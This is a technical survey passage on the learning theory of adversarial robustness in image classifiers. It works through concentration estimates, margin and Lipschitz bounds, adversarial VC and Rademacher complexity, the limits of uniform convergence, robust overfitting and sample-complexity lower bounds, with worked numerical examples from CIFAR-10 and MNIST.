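### Whether images are like this

Mahloujifar and colleagues asked whether real images behave like Gaussian data. The concentration function of a distribution gives the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of a set containing at least a share α of them. A classifier with error rate α therefore has an error-region risk of at least that value. If the value is near 100%, no classifier can be robust unless it makes almost no errors.

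To estimate the function, they searched for sets that grow slowly. For ℓ∞ perturbations, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, put boxes around the clusters and took everything outside the boxes as a hypothetical error region. They then counted the test images inside the region and those within ε of it. The search can itself fail to generalize, because a region that grows slowly on the training images may grow quickly on new ones. Boxes are simple enough for a theorem to bound this difference. When they tried regions defined by neural networks, they saw a large gap between training and test data.

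The table compares their regions with trained networks that have similar ordinary error rates.

| Data and radius | Region | Region after growth | Network's error | Network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST digits, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, an adversary succeeds against the network on 53% of images. In principle, the network's errors could be arranged so that the adversary succeeds on only about 29%, and concentration cannot explain the difference. On MNIST under ℓ∞ perturbations, the adversary's success rate against the network was already close to the corresponding estimate.

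Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found regions that grow even more slowly. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they raised the estimated share of images that could remain robust from about 82% to above 93%.

They also extended the isoperimetric inequality to other norms, which helps to explain these small numbers. For standard Gaussian data and ℓ∞ perturbations, the slowest-growing region is a half-space that depends on one coordinate. At radius 0.1, such a half-space with probability 1% grows only to about 1.3% in any number of dimensions. The error region of the weak-features classifier grows from 0.13% to 99.87% at nearly the same radius, although its data are also Gaussian within each class. The boundary of this region runs diagonally, so small changes to all the coordinates add up. The isoperimetric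 limit applies to the best possible shape for an error region, and the error regions of trained classifiers can have much worse shapes.

These estimates may be too optimistic about what a classifier can achieve, since the search can place errors on any images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that concentration alone does not give a realistic limit because it ignores the labels. A real classifier tends to err on ambiguous images, which need not be far from the others.

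Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from label ambiguity. If some images have no certain label, even the best classifier makes errors, and requiring it to give one answer across a whole ball adds more. They calculate a ceiling of 67.49% for certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, when published methods had reached 62.84%. This calculation depends on estimates of label uncertainty, so it is much less secure than a theorem about a known distribution. It also measures failure against the original label, so the 67% does not contradict the 93%.

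### Large margins and slowly changing outputs

An ordinary bound can control the robust risk if the network's outputs cannot change quickly. Suppose that the network computes a score f_k(x) for each class k and answers with the highest. A score has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance t never changes the score by more than Lt. Let m(x, y) be the margin over the highest-scoring rival:

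m(x, y) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x)

When an adversary moves x by at most ε, the correct score falls by at most Lε and each rival's score rises by at most Lε. The margin therefore falls by at most 2Lε. If it was above 2Lε, it remains positive, and the network is correct everywhere in the ball. Hence

R_ε(f) ≤ P( m(x, y) ≤ 2Lε )

The right-hand side is the expected margin loss, which involves no adversary. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines this loss as 1 when the margin is at or below a threshold and 0 otherwise.

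To bound it from a sample, choose a width γ > 0 and define a loss that is 1 for margins up to 2Lε, falls in a straight line to 0 at 2Lε + γ, and stays at 0 beyond. This loss is never smaller than the margin loss at 2Lε and never larger than the margin loss at 2Lε + γ. Putting it into the Rademacher bound from the first section gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_ε(f) ≤ (share of the sample with margin at most 2Lε + γ) + C(γ, n, δ)

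The complexity term is the same as in the ordinary margin bound, which is the case ε = 0. It depends on the slope 1/γ of the loss's sloping part, which does not change when that part is shifted by 2Lε. The adversary only raises the margin an example needs to count as safe. The same L must hold for every network in the class, unless one fixes a list of values for L in advance and divides δ among them.

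This approach avoids two difficulties of the transfer argument. Adding the adversary does not increase the complexity term, and there is no need to compute a maximum over a ball, since running the network once on each clean example gives that example's margin. But the approach requires a bound on margins, because a bound on the error rate alone limits only the probability that the margin is zero or less.

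For the weak-features classifier, the result is exact. We can take its two scores to be ±s/2, where s is the sum of the features divided by √d. Each score has Lipschitz constant √d/2 in the ℓ∞ norm, so at ε = 6/√d the required margin is 2Lε = 6. The margins are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so 99.87% of them are at or below 6, which equals the robust risk.

For deep networks, the difficulty is finding a small L. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix has a Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm equal to the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The usual activation functions do not increase distances, so the product of the layers' norms is a valid L for the whole network. For ten layers, this product is 1 if each norm is 1, but 2.5¹⁰ ≈ 9,500 if each norm is 2.5.

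An example with a margin of 10 is safe against every perturbation of ℓ2 length less than 5 if L = 1, but the guaranteed radius is only about 0.0005 if L = 9,500. Changing one of the 3,072 numbers in an image by a single step on the 0–255 scale is a larger perturbation, with a length of 0.004. Only the ratio of margin to L matters, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both by ten. Forcing L down to 1 therefore improves the guarantee only if the margins shrink by a smaller factor than L does.

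The product of norms can greatly overestimate the network's sensitivity, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not map to the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Neural Expansion* (2026) replaces most of the product with the network's sensitivity at one input, measured by the largest singular value of its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the last hidden layer. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, typically only 10 to 15 of the singular values were significantly above zero, so the network was insensitive to most directions, although an adversary can still use the few sensitive ones. The resulting radius is also guaranteed only if there is a bound on how far the network departs from its linear approximation near the input, and observing a good fit at some points does not provide one.

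The product of norms also appears in the complexity terms of spectral-norm robust bounds. Randomized smoothing instead averages over noise, which makes the output change more slowly with the input.

### "Robustness implies generalization"

A theorem by Xu and Mannor derives good generalization from robustness, where "robustness" means something other than adversarial robustness. The theorem is often summarized in a way that can give the impression that good generalization is a sign of robustness.

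Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, restate it. Divide the space of all examples (x, y) into K cells. A learning algorithm is robust with tolerance τ if, for every training example and every possible example in the same cell, the losses of the trained classifier differ by at most τ. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + τ + √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

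The proof compares the population with the sample cell by cell. The share of training examples in each cell is close to the cell's true probability, and the square-root term bounds the total discrepancy. Within a cell, the losses on a new example and a training example differ by at most τ.

The converse is false, so a small gap between risk and empirical risk does not imply robustness. The weak-features classifier is a counterexample. An algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns this classifier, the sign of the sum, has an expected gap of zero, but an adversary defeats the classifier 99.87% of the time.

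Even τ = 0 does not imply adversarial robustness. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" on one half of the input space and "cat" on the other. With one cell for each combination of half and label, K is 4 and the loss is constant within every cell, so τ = 0. But if all the inputs lie within ε of the boundary between the halves, an adversary can flip every prediction by moving each input across it. The definition only requires examples in the same cell to have similar losses, so losses can be high and can differ between cells.

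The number of cells, K, must also be small. With 50,000 examples, the square root alone exceeds 1 once K passes about 36,000. Halving the range of one pixel value doubles K, so in a 3,072-dimensional image space, only 15 pixel values can be halved before K passes that limit. The resulting cells are vastly larger than the balls an adversary uses. Data that lie near a low-dimensional surface may allow a better division.

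Kawaguchi and colleagues later reduced the dependence on K to a logarithm, but added a factor for the number of cells that contain training data. Than and colleagues found that τ can still make the bound vacuous. With the 0-1 loss, τ equals 1 if even one cell contains a training example and a possible example with different losses. They prove that this happens even to the best possible classifier when the classes overlap.

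Their bounds use the trained network instead of the algorithm, and they weight each cell's tolerance by its share of the training examples, so one bad cell adds only in proportion to that share. Another version also replaces the largest loss difference within a cell with the average difference. In their experiments, two of the new bounds were often non-vacuous for networks pretrained on ImageNet. These are still bounds on ordinary risk, with a measure of local robustness on the right-hand side. Averaging within cells makes them tighter but less relevant to adversarial robustness, because a small pocket of errors barely changes a cell's average, even if an adversary could reach it from every input in the cell.

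## Bounds that hold for every network in a class, with the robust loss put in

Premise 2 of the transfer argument is that the complexity term stays small when the robust loss replaces the ordinary one. In the union bound, the loss can affect this term only through the number of networks, which an adversary does not change. But for networks of realistic size, the term is so large that the bound is vacuous even with the ordinary loss.

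VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are the two classic alternatives to counting the networks in a class. Both give uniform bounds, which hold for every classifier in the class at once, and an adversary can increase both measures.

### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of two-label classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the classifiers on a number line that answer "dog" to the right of some threshold and "cat" to the left have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points, no threshold labels the left one "dog" and the right one "cat". Half-spaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, which is 3,073 for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

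A class with VC dimension v can label m inputs in at most (em/v)^v ways if m ≥ v, even if the class is infinite. This number takes the place of |F| in the union bound. One standard version of the resulting theorem has the complexity term

√( (8/n) × ( v ln(2en/v) + ln(4/δ) ) )

With v = 3,073, n = 50,000 and δ = 1%, this is about 1.48, so the bound is vacuous even for linear classifiers on small images. It is usually much looser for neural networks, because their VC dimension tends to grow with the number of parameters.

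Without an adversary, a class produces as many labellings as patterns of errors, since the true labels convert one into the other, but under attack the two counts differ. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) gives each classifier a third output, "always wrong", at inputs where its prediction changes within the perturbation ball. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of robust errors. Replacing v with this dimension gives a valid bound on the robust risk.

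For half-spaces in d dimensions, Cullina and colleagues prove that the adversarial VC dimension is still d + 1 when the adversary can move each input within an ℓp ball of radius ε, with p ≥ 1. The weights can be scaled so that an input's score equals its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier is wrong. Each distance is then a linear function of the d weights and the threshold, so the possible lists of distances for n examples lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1. An example is robustly correct if its distance exceeds ε, so the signs of the list after subtracting ε from every entry show which examples are errors.

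If n > d + 1, some nonzero list c is perpendicular to this subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least zero. The inner product of c with any shifted list is −ε times that sum, so it is at most zero. A shifted list with the same signs as c would have a positive inner product with c, so no half-space can produce that pattern of signs. The class therefore cannot produce all patterns on more than d + 1 examples.

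For other classes, the dimension can rise. In an example by Cullina and colleagues, inputs are points with whole-number coordinates, and each classifier answers "cat" at one point and "dog" everywhere else. The VC dimension is 1, because no classifier answers "cat" at two points. Now let the adversary change every coordinate by at most 1, and take two dogs at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The adversary's success depends on where the classifier has its "cat" point:

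| "Cat" point | Dog at (−1, 1) | Dog at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | fooled | fooled |
| (0, 1) | fooled | safe |
| (1, 0) | safe | fooled |
| (1, 1) | safe | safe |

All four patterns occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. The same construction in d dimensions gives at least d.

### A class that no confined learner can learn

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives a more extreme example. It can be described with m dog photographs whose balls do not overlap. Each of the 2^m subsets of the photographs has its own classifier, which answers "cat" at one point inside the ball of each photograph in the subset and "dog" everywhere else. No two classifiers share a "cat" point, and none of these points is a photograph itself. With m = 3, there are 8 classifiers and 12 "cat" points.

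The VC dimension of this class is at most 1, because every classifier gives two "cat" points the same label if they belong to the same classifier, and no classifier answers "cat" at both if they belong to different ones. Yet for every subset of the photographs, some classifier errs under attack on exactly that subset, so the robust losses have VC dimension at least m, which can be as large as we like.

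This gap can make learning impossible for a proper learner, which must return a classifier from the class. In one example, the class contains only the classifiers that an adversary can fool on exactly m of 3m photographs. The data distribution is uniform over 2m of the photographs, chosen at random and all labelled "dog". The classifier that is vulnerable only on the other m photographs has a robust risk of zero. A learner given m examples sees at most m of the 2m photographs, so at least half of the photographs it has not seen also belong to the 2m. Whichever classifier it returns is vulnerable on m photographs, and on average at least m/2 of these are among the 2m, so the average robust risk is at least 1/4. It follows that the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, the form in which Montasser and colleagues state the result. By combining such classes for every m, they obtain a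 single class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

An improper learner, which may return any classifier, can easily solve this problem by returning the majority vote of any three classifiers in the construction. At most one of them outputs "cat" at any given point, so the majority vote is "dog" everywhere.

Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every adversary. Their learner trains classifiers robustly on small subsets of the sample and combines them by boosting, which builds an accurate vote from weak classifiers. The vote is correct at every permitted perturbation of every training example. A small part of the sample is enough to reconstruct it, so the remaining examples work much like a test set. This argument needs no uniform bound on the robust losses of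 the class, but it can require a sample size exponential in the VC dimension.

Adversarial training, which minimizes the average robust loss over networks of one architecture, is a proper learner. The theorem shows that a small VC dimension alone does not guarantee that adversarial training works, but it does not show that the method fails for real networks. Its construction needs classifiers that give isolated wrong answers at arbitrarily many separate points. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a proper learner succeeds if a second class, made up of the regions where each classifier's answer can change under attack, also has finite VC dimension. The paper conjectures that most natural classes meet this condition.

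If each perturbation ball contains at most k points, the robust errors on n examples depend only on the classifier's outputs at nk points. A class of VC dimension v can produce at most (enk/v)^v different sets of outputs at those points, so its adversarial VC dimension grows at most like v log k. If each pixel value can change by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, a 32 by 32 colour image has up to 17^3072 perturbed versions. The adversarial VC dimension of a class with v = 1 could then be about 12,560, which is far too large for a useful bound from 50,000 examples.

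### Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers

The VC dimension of half-spaces does not depend on the size of the weights or on how far the data lie from the boundary. Rademacher complexity, which measures how strongly a class can correlate with random signs, can depend on both. Suppose there are two examples and every output is +1 or −1. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because its correlation with random signs averages to zero. Adding the function's exact opposite raises the complexity to 1/2, because half of the time one of the two functions matches both signs, and the rest of the time each function has correlation zero. A class that can match any signs has complexity 1.

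For linear scores ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W and signs σ₁, …, σₙ, the best w points in the direction of the signed sum of the inputs, so the complexity is W/n times the average length of that sum. If no input is longer than B, this is at most WB/√n, which does not depend explicitly on the number of dimensions.

Under ℓ∞ perturbations, we can find the worst case exactly. The classifier is right on (x, y), with y = ±1, if y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. To make this number as small as possible, the adversary moves each coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, and a move in coordinate j costs ε|w_j|. Adding up the coordinates gives

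min over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of y⟨w, x′⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁

For the dog classifier, ‖w‖₁ is 153.6, which at ε = 8/255 gives the loss of 4.8 found in the first section. The correlation with the random signs becomes 1/n times

⟨w, Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ Σ σᵢ

The first term is the same as without an adversary, up to a relabelling of the signs. The second contains a sum of n random signs, which is typically about √n away from zero. When the sum is negative, a classifier with a large ℓ1 norm has a higher correlation with the signs. A vector with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W can have an ℓ1 norm of up to W√d, when all its weights are equally large, so the adversary adds at most εW√d/√n to the complexity. Yin and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as the ordinary one, and at least a constant times εW√d/√n. If the class limits the ℓ1 norm to W instead, the factor √d disappears.

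The margin bound in the previous section doesn't have this extra term because it subtracts the same amount, 2Lε, from every classifier's margin. Here the amount differs between classifiers, and these differences can help the class fit random signs. Subtracting a common amount keeps the complexity lower but is pessimistic for classifiers with small ℓ1 norms.

Khim and Loh (*Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, 2019) independently derived a similar bound, whose extra term is proportional to the largest permitted ℓ1 norm. They conclude that adversarial perturbations have a somewhat limited effect on generalization error, whereas Yin and colleagues emphasize that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable. The two bounds are nearly the same mathematically, and which interpretation is better depends on the data.

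If the 3072 pixel values of a colour image have a root mean square of 0.5, the image has length 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 28. At ε = 8/255, ε√d is only about 1.7, so the adversary adds less than a tenth to the complexity. This addition does grow with the dimension, but the lengths of such images also grow with √d. MNIST digits are mostly black and have a length of about 9, while ε√d at the common radius of 0.3 is 8.4, so the complexity could nearly double.

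For the colour images, the robust loss may increase the empirical term more than the complexity term. Subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from every margin can turn many correctly classified training examples into robust errors, even if the complexity term hardly changes.

### Why the usual proof fails for deep networks

For networks with several layers, the worst perturbation has no simple formula, and the standard proofs no longer apply. These proofs work layer by layer, treating the outputs of the earlier layers on the training sample as a fixed set of inputs to the next layer and bounding how much that layer adds to the complexity of the class.

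Under attack, the inputs are no longer fixed. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that the worst perturbation depends on all the layers. The worst input for the first three layers of a network generally differs from the worst input for all four, so a bound for three layers does not lead directly to one for four. Two networks with slightly different weights also have different worst inputs, which makes their losses harder to compare.

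#### Replacing the robust loss with a larger one

Khim and Loh avoid the maximum with their tree transform, which gives the adversary a separate perturbation for every path from the first layer to the output. This makes the adversary stronger than the real one, so the resulting loss is an upper bound on the robust loss. This loss also has an explicit formula without a maximum, so the layer-by-layer proof works again.

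The new loss can be much larger than the true one. If two hidden neurons compute the same value and the output is their difference, the output is zero whatever the adversary does. But the tree transform can lower one neuron by ε and raise the other by ε, so the output appears to move by 2ε.

Yin and colleagues instead use a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the maximization over the ball with an easier problem whose maximum is at least as large. The relaxation applies to networks with one hidden layer. If the ℓ1 norm of the first layer's weights is bounded, their complexity term has no explicit √d.

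Xiao and colleagues object that such results bound the generalization gap of the substitute loss, not the robust generalization gap. They are right, but this matters less to someone who only wants a risk certificate, because the robust risk is at most the substitute risk, which is at most the substitute's sample average plus its complexity term. The relaxation can also be computed in polynomial time, which helps with premise 3. However, the substitute's sample average may be so large that the bound is useless even with unlimited data.

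#### Measuring the margin at every layer

Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, keep the robust loss but change the definition of the margin. They perturb the output of every layer and measure the size of each perturbation relative to the norm of that layer's input. The all-layer margin m(x, y) is the smallest combined size of these perturbations that makes the network misclassify x. The margin is zero if the network already misclassifies x without them.

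Changing a layer's weights by a matrix of spectral norm t moves the layer's output by at most t times the length of its input, which a perturbation of size t could also do. Networks with similar weights therefore have similar all-layer margins. This lets Wei and Ma add up the complexities of the layers, C₁ to C_k, where many other bounds multiply norms. For a network that makes no errors on the training set, they prove a bound of the form

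error rate ≲ (C₁ + … + C_k)/√n × √(average of 1/m² over the sample) × log² n

plus a smaller term. For the robust version, they replace the quantities measured at each training example with their worst values in the ball around it. The proof carries over because taking a minimum over the ball does not increase differences: if two functions differ by at most t at every point, their minima differ by at most t.

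Yin and colleagues showed that a product of norms is unavoidable in any bound on the Rademacher complexity of a network's output. This result does not apply to Wei and Ma's bound because it does not use the output margin. But their bound leaves a constant unspecified, written as ≲, so it does not give a number for a particular network. Its robust version also requires worst-case values over a ball, which are hard to compute for a deep network, so premise 3 remains a problem.

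#### Covering the weights

Xiao and colleagues bound the complexity of the robust loss directly. They choose a finite set of networks so that every network in the class has weights close to those of one in the set. They then need to show that networks with similar weights have similar robust losses, even though their worst inputs differ.

Let h₁ and h₂ be the losses of two networks around one example, and suppose h₁ has the larger maximum. At the point where h₁ reaches its maximum, h₂ is at most its own maximum, so the difference between the losses there is at least the difference between the maxima. A single input, which the paper calls an intermediate adversarial example, is therefore enough to compare the two robust losses. The comparison no longer needs a formula for the worst perturbation, and it works at any depth.

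### One network bound, term by term

For ℓ∞ perturbations, several classes and ReLU activations, the theorem of Xiao and colleagues bounds the complexity of the robust loss by

(48 / (γ√n)) × √d (B + ε) × √(N ln(3l)) × M₁M₂⋯M_l

Here l is the number of layers, and the other symbols enter as follows:

- γ is the required margin. The empirical term counts a training example as an error if any permitted perturbation brings its margin down to γ or less.
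- √d (B + ε) limits the Euclidean length of a perturbed input, where B is the largest absolute value of any coordinate.
- N is the number of weights. It appears because the proof covers the space of weights.
- M_j is the largest permitted Frobenius norm of layer j, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

A small network with layers of 3,072, 100, 100 and 10 units has three weight matrices and 318,200 weights. If it is trained on 50,000 images at ε = 8/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the complexity is about 10,000 × M₁M₂M₃/γ, and the generalization bound uses twice that value.

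No training method can make this bound useful. The input has length at most 55, and the network's output is at most M₁M₂M₃ times as long as its input, so no margin can exceed about 78 × M₁M₂M₃. If γ is larger than that, every training example counts as an error. If γ is smaller, the doubled complexity term is at least about 260 (26,000%). The term shrinks as 1/√n, so getting it below 100% would take more than three billion images.

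The product of norms is also a problem for deeper networks. A 100 by 100 matrix that leaves every vector unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10, so ten such layers contribute a factor of ten billion without changing their input. Xiao and colleagues report that their bounds exceed 10⁹ for VGG networks (deep image classifiers) trained on CIFAR-10.

The adversary adds little to these numbers directly, because the radius ε appears only in B + ε, which rises from 1 to 1.03. With ε = 0, the same formula bounds the ordinary complexity and is just as vacuous. Indirectly, the adversary makes the bound grow with the width of the layers, because the proof covers the weights. The best comparable bound for the ordinary loss does not grow with width. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains the product of norms but not the width, so a better proof might remove the width but not the product.

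The other problem arises in training. In experiments with 88 VGG models, Xiao and colleagues found that the product of norms divided by the margin was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the norms and improved generalization but worsened the fit to the training data, and at the highest setting training failed completely.

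### Can any uniform bound work?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that these bounds may stay vacuous even if the class is shrunk to the networks that training actually produces. They construct cases where a trained classifier has a low error rate but misclassifies every example in some other sample that is just as typical as the training sample. A uniform bound has to cover this combination of classifier and sample, so it must allow for a gap of nearly 100% between the error on a sample and the true error rate.

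A version of their linear example with convenient numbers shows how this can happen. There are 1,000 training examples. Each input consists of a weak signal, equal to the label y = ±1 times 0.022, and 100,000 coordinates of Gaussian noise. The noise does not depend on the label, and the noise vector has length about 1. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the sum as its weight vector w.

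For a new example, the signal contributes about 0.5 to the margin y⟨w, x⟩, and the noise contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. An error requires the noise to fall about five standard deviations below its mean, so the error rate is below one in a million. For a training example, the noise also contributes about +1, because w contains that noise vector. If the noise in every training example is reversed while the signals and labels stay the same, this contribution becomes −1, the margins fall to about −0.5, and the same classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original.

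The risk measured on the reversed sample is higher than the true risk, so a bound that only limits how far the true risk exceeds the measured risk could still hold. But the Rademacher theorem bounds the gap in both directions with the same complexity term. If a class contains the classifiers that this learner produces from typical samples, its complexity must therefore be about 1/2 or more, which makes the bound vacuous.

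The construction resembles an adversarial attack because the bad sample is chosen after training, with knowledge of the classifier. But reversing the noise moves an input by about twice its own length, while a typical new input is only about 0.013 from the decision boundary. The reversed inputs are also typical draws from the data distribution, which adversarial examples need not be.

Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment with a neural network is closer to an attack. The two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Moving each training point by 0.1 onto the other sphere changes its true label, but the trained network still predicts the original label. Each moved point is therefore an adversarial example under the error-region definition, but not under the corrupted-instance definition used by the robust loss, which compares the prediction with the original point's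 label.

The linear example extends to the robust loss. If the adversary can move each input by at most 0.005 in Euclidean distance, the margin of a new example falls by about 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3, because the weight vector has length about 39. The margin is still three standard deviations above zero, so the robust risk is about 0.1%. On the reversed sample, the robust loss is 100%, so a two-sided uniform bound on the robust generalization gap must also be vacuous, even for a classifier that is robust at this radius.

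## How much robustness is lost between training and test data

If a bound R_ε(f) ≤ R̂_ε(f) + C on the robust risk is valid, its complexity term C must be at least as large as the robust generalization gap, R_ε(f) − R̂_ε(f). A measured gap therefore shows how small C can be.

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) measured both gaps for VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. It measured the ordinary gaps on networks with ordinary training and the robust gaps on networks with adversarial training. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

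| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Robust gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |

For the CIFAR-10 network, even a perfect theory could not bring C below 51%, because the network really does fail that much more often on new images than on training images. The rest of the bound is looseness, and there is a lot of it, since the spectral-norm bound in the same paper exceeds 10,000 on all three data sets.

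These gaps were measured with attacks, which underestimate the robust loss on both training and test images, so the true gaps could be somewhat larger or smaller.

### Robust overfitting

In practice, adversarial training alternates between attacking a batch of training images and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) attacked test images throughout training to track the network's robustness on new data. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 and cut the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) after 100 and 150 passes through the data.

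The robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the robust loss on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, people usually train for as long as they can because the test error tends to keep falling.

The same thing happened on other data, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers):

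| Data, norm and radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest error is biased slightly downward because the network was selected for its performance on the test images. But this selection cannot explain the rise in error on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack. With 10,000 test images and 200 saved networks, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound imply with 99% confidence that every measured error is within 2.3 percentage points of its true value. The true error under this attack therefore rose by at least 3.6 points.

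Early stopping, which means using the network saved before its robust test error starts to rise, reduced that error as much as several years of algorithmic improvements had. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the 43.4% robust error reported for TRADES, the method that adds a term for the boundary error. TRADES also needed early stopping to reach that figure, and when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Larger networks did better overall but still overfitted during training. Weight penalties and standard image augmentation did not beat early stopping.

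The one exception was extra unlabelled data. With it, test performance varied wildly from one pass to the next, but at some points it was better than with early stopping alone.

The networks in the tables above were trained only on the original images, with methods that are now several years old. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* by Xu and Zhang lists extra training data among the remedies that have since helped, so the best current networks may well have smaller gaps.

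### One example for accuracy, more for robustness

Extra data may help so much because a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy can be too small for robustness, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suspected in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their CIFAR-10 network could fit the training set even under attack, but it correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of clean ones.

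They proved that such a difference can occur in a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ + noise, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d. The noise in each of the d coordinates is an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ. If d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate is five times the size of the signal.

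Given one example, the learner sets w = yx, which is θ plus noise, and classifies new inputs by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. On a new example, the margin y⟨w, x⟩ has a mean of about 10,000, because the signal in each coordinate contributes 1 and the noise in w largely averages out. The standard deviation is σ‖w‖₂, or about 2,550. An error occurs only if the margin falls nearly four standard deviations below its mean, so the ordinary error rate is about 0.005%.

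An adversary who can change every coordinate by ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The coordinates of w have an average absolute value of about 4.1. Most of this is noise, which does not cancel because the norm adds absolute values. At ε = 1/4, the attack lowers the margin by about 10,200, slightly more than the mean margin, so the robust risk is about 53%. On the training example, the margin is ‖w‖₂², or about 260,000, so the attack fails. The robust gap is 53 points, while the ordinary gap is almost zero.

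With n examples, the learner can average the vectors yx. The average still has mean θ, but the noise in each coordinate shrinks to 5/√n. With three examples, the robust risk falls to about 0.5%.

To see how the number grows with the dimension, let σ = 0.5 × d^(1/4), which keeps the ordinary problem about equally easy. While noise dominates w, its ℓ1 norm is about 0.8dσ/√n, so the attack costs about 0.4εd^(5/4)/√n. This has to be less than the mean margin d, which requires

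n > 0.16 ε² √d

With a million coordinates and ε = 1/4, one training example gives an ordinary error rate near 0.003% but a robust risk of almost 100%. Getting the robust risk below 1% takes about 15 examples.

#### Why no algorithm can do much better

Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound for every learning algorithm, so the difficulty is not just due to averaging being a poor method. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust risk is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, or almost 50%.

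This theorem assumes that each coordinate of θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the learner has a best estimate m of θ. When n is small, the examples contain little information about θ, so the coordinates of m are also small, typically about √n/σ. The largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times that. If the largest is at most ε, the adversary can subtract ym from the input, which leaves the signal y(θ − m). Given the training examples, θ − m is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so the learner cannot distinguish attacked inputs from the two classes, and any classifier is wrong half the time. Substituting σ proportional to d^(1/4) into the condition that the largest coordinate of m is at most ε gives the threshold in the theorem.

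Somebody who knew θ could classify robustly. With w = θ, the attack lowers the mean margin only from 10,000 to 7,500, which is still 15 standard deviations above zero. The learner falls short here only because it has too little information about θ, whereas in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy and robustness conflict however much data one has.

The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, so it does not show that CIFAR-10 is √3,072 ≈ 55 times too small. Its constants are unspecified, and in the example above the number rose from one to three. The result also depends on how the data are distributed. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 removes every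 perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which may partly explain why their robust gap is so much smaller than that of CIFAR-10.

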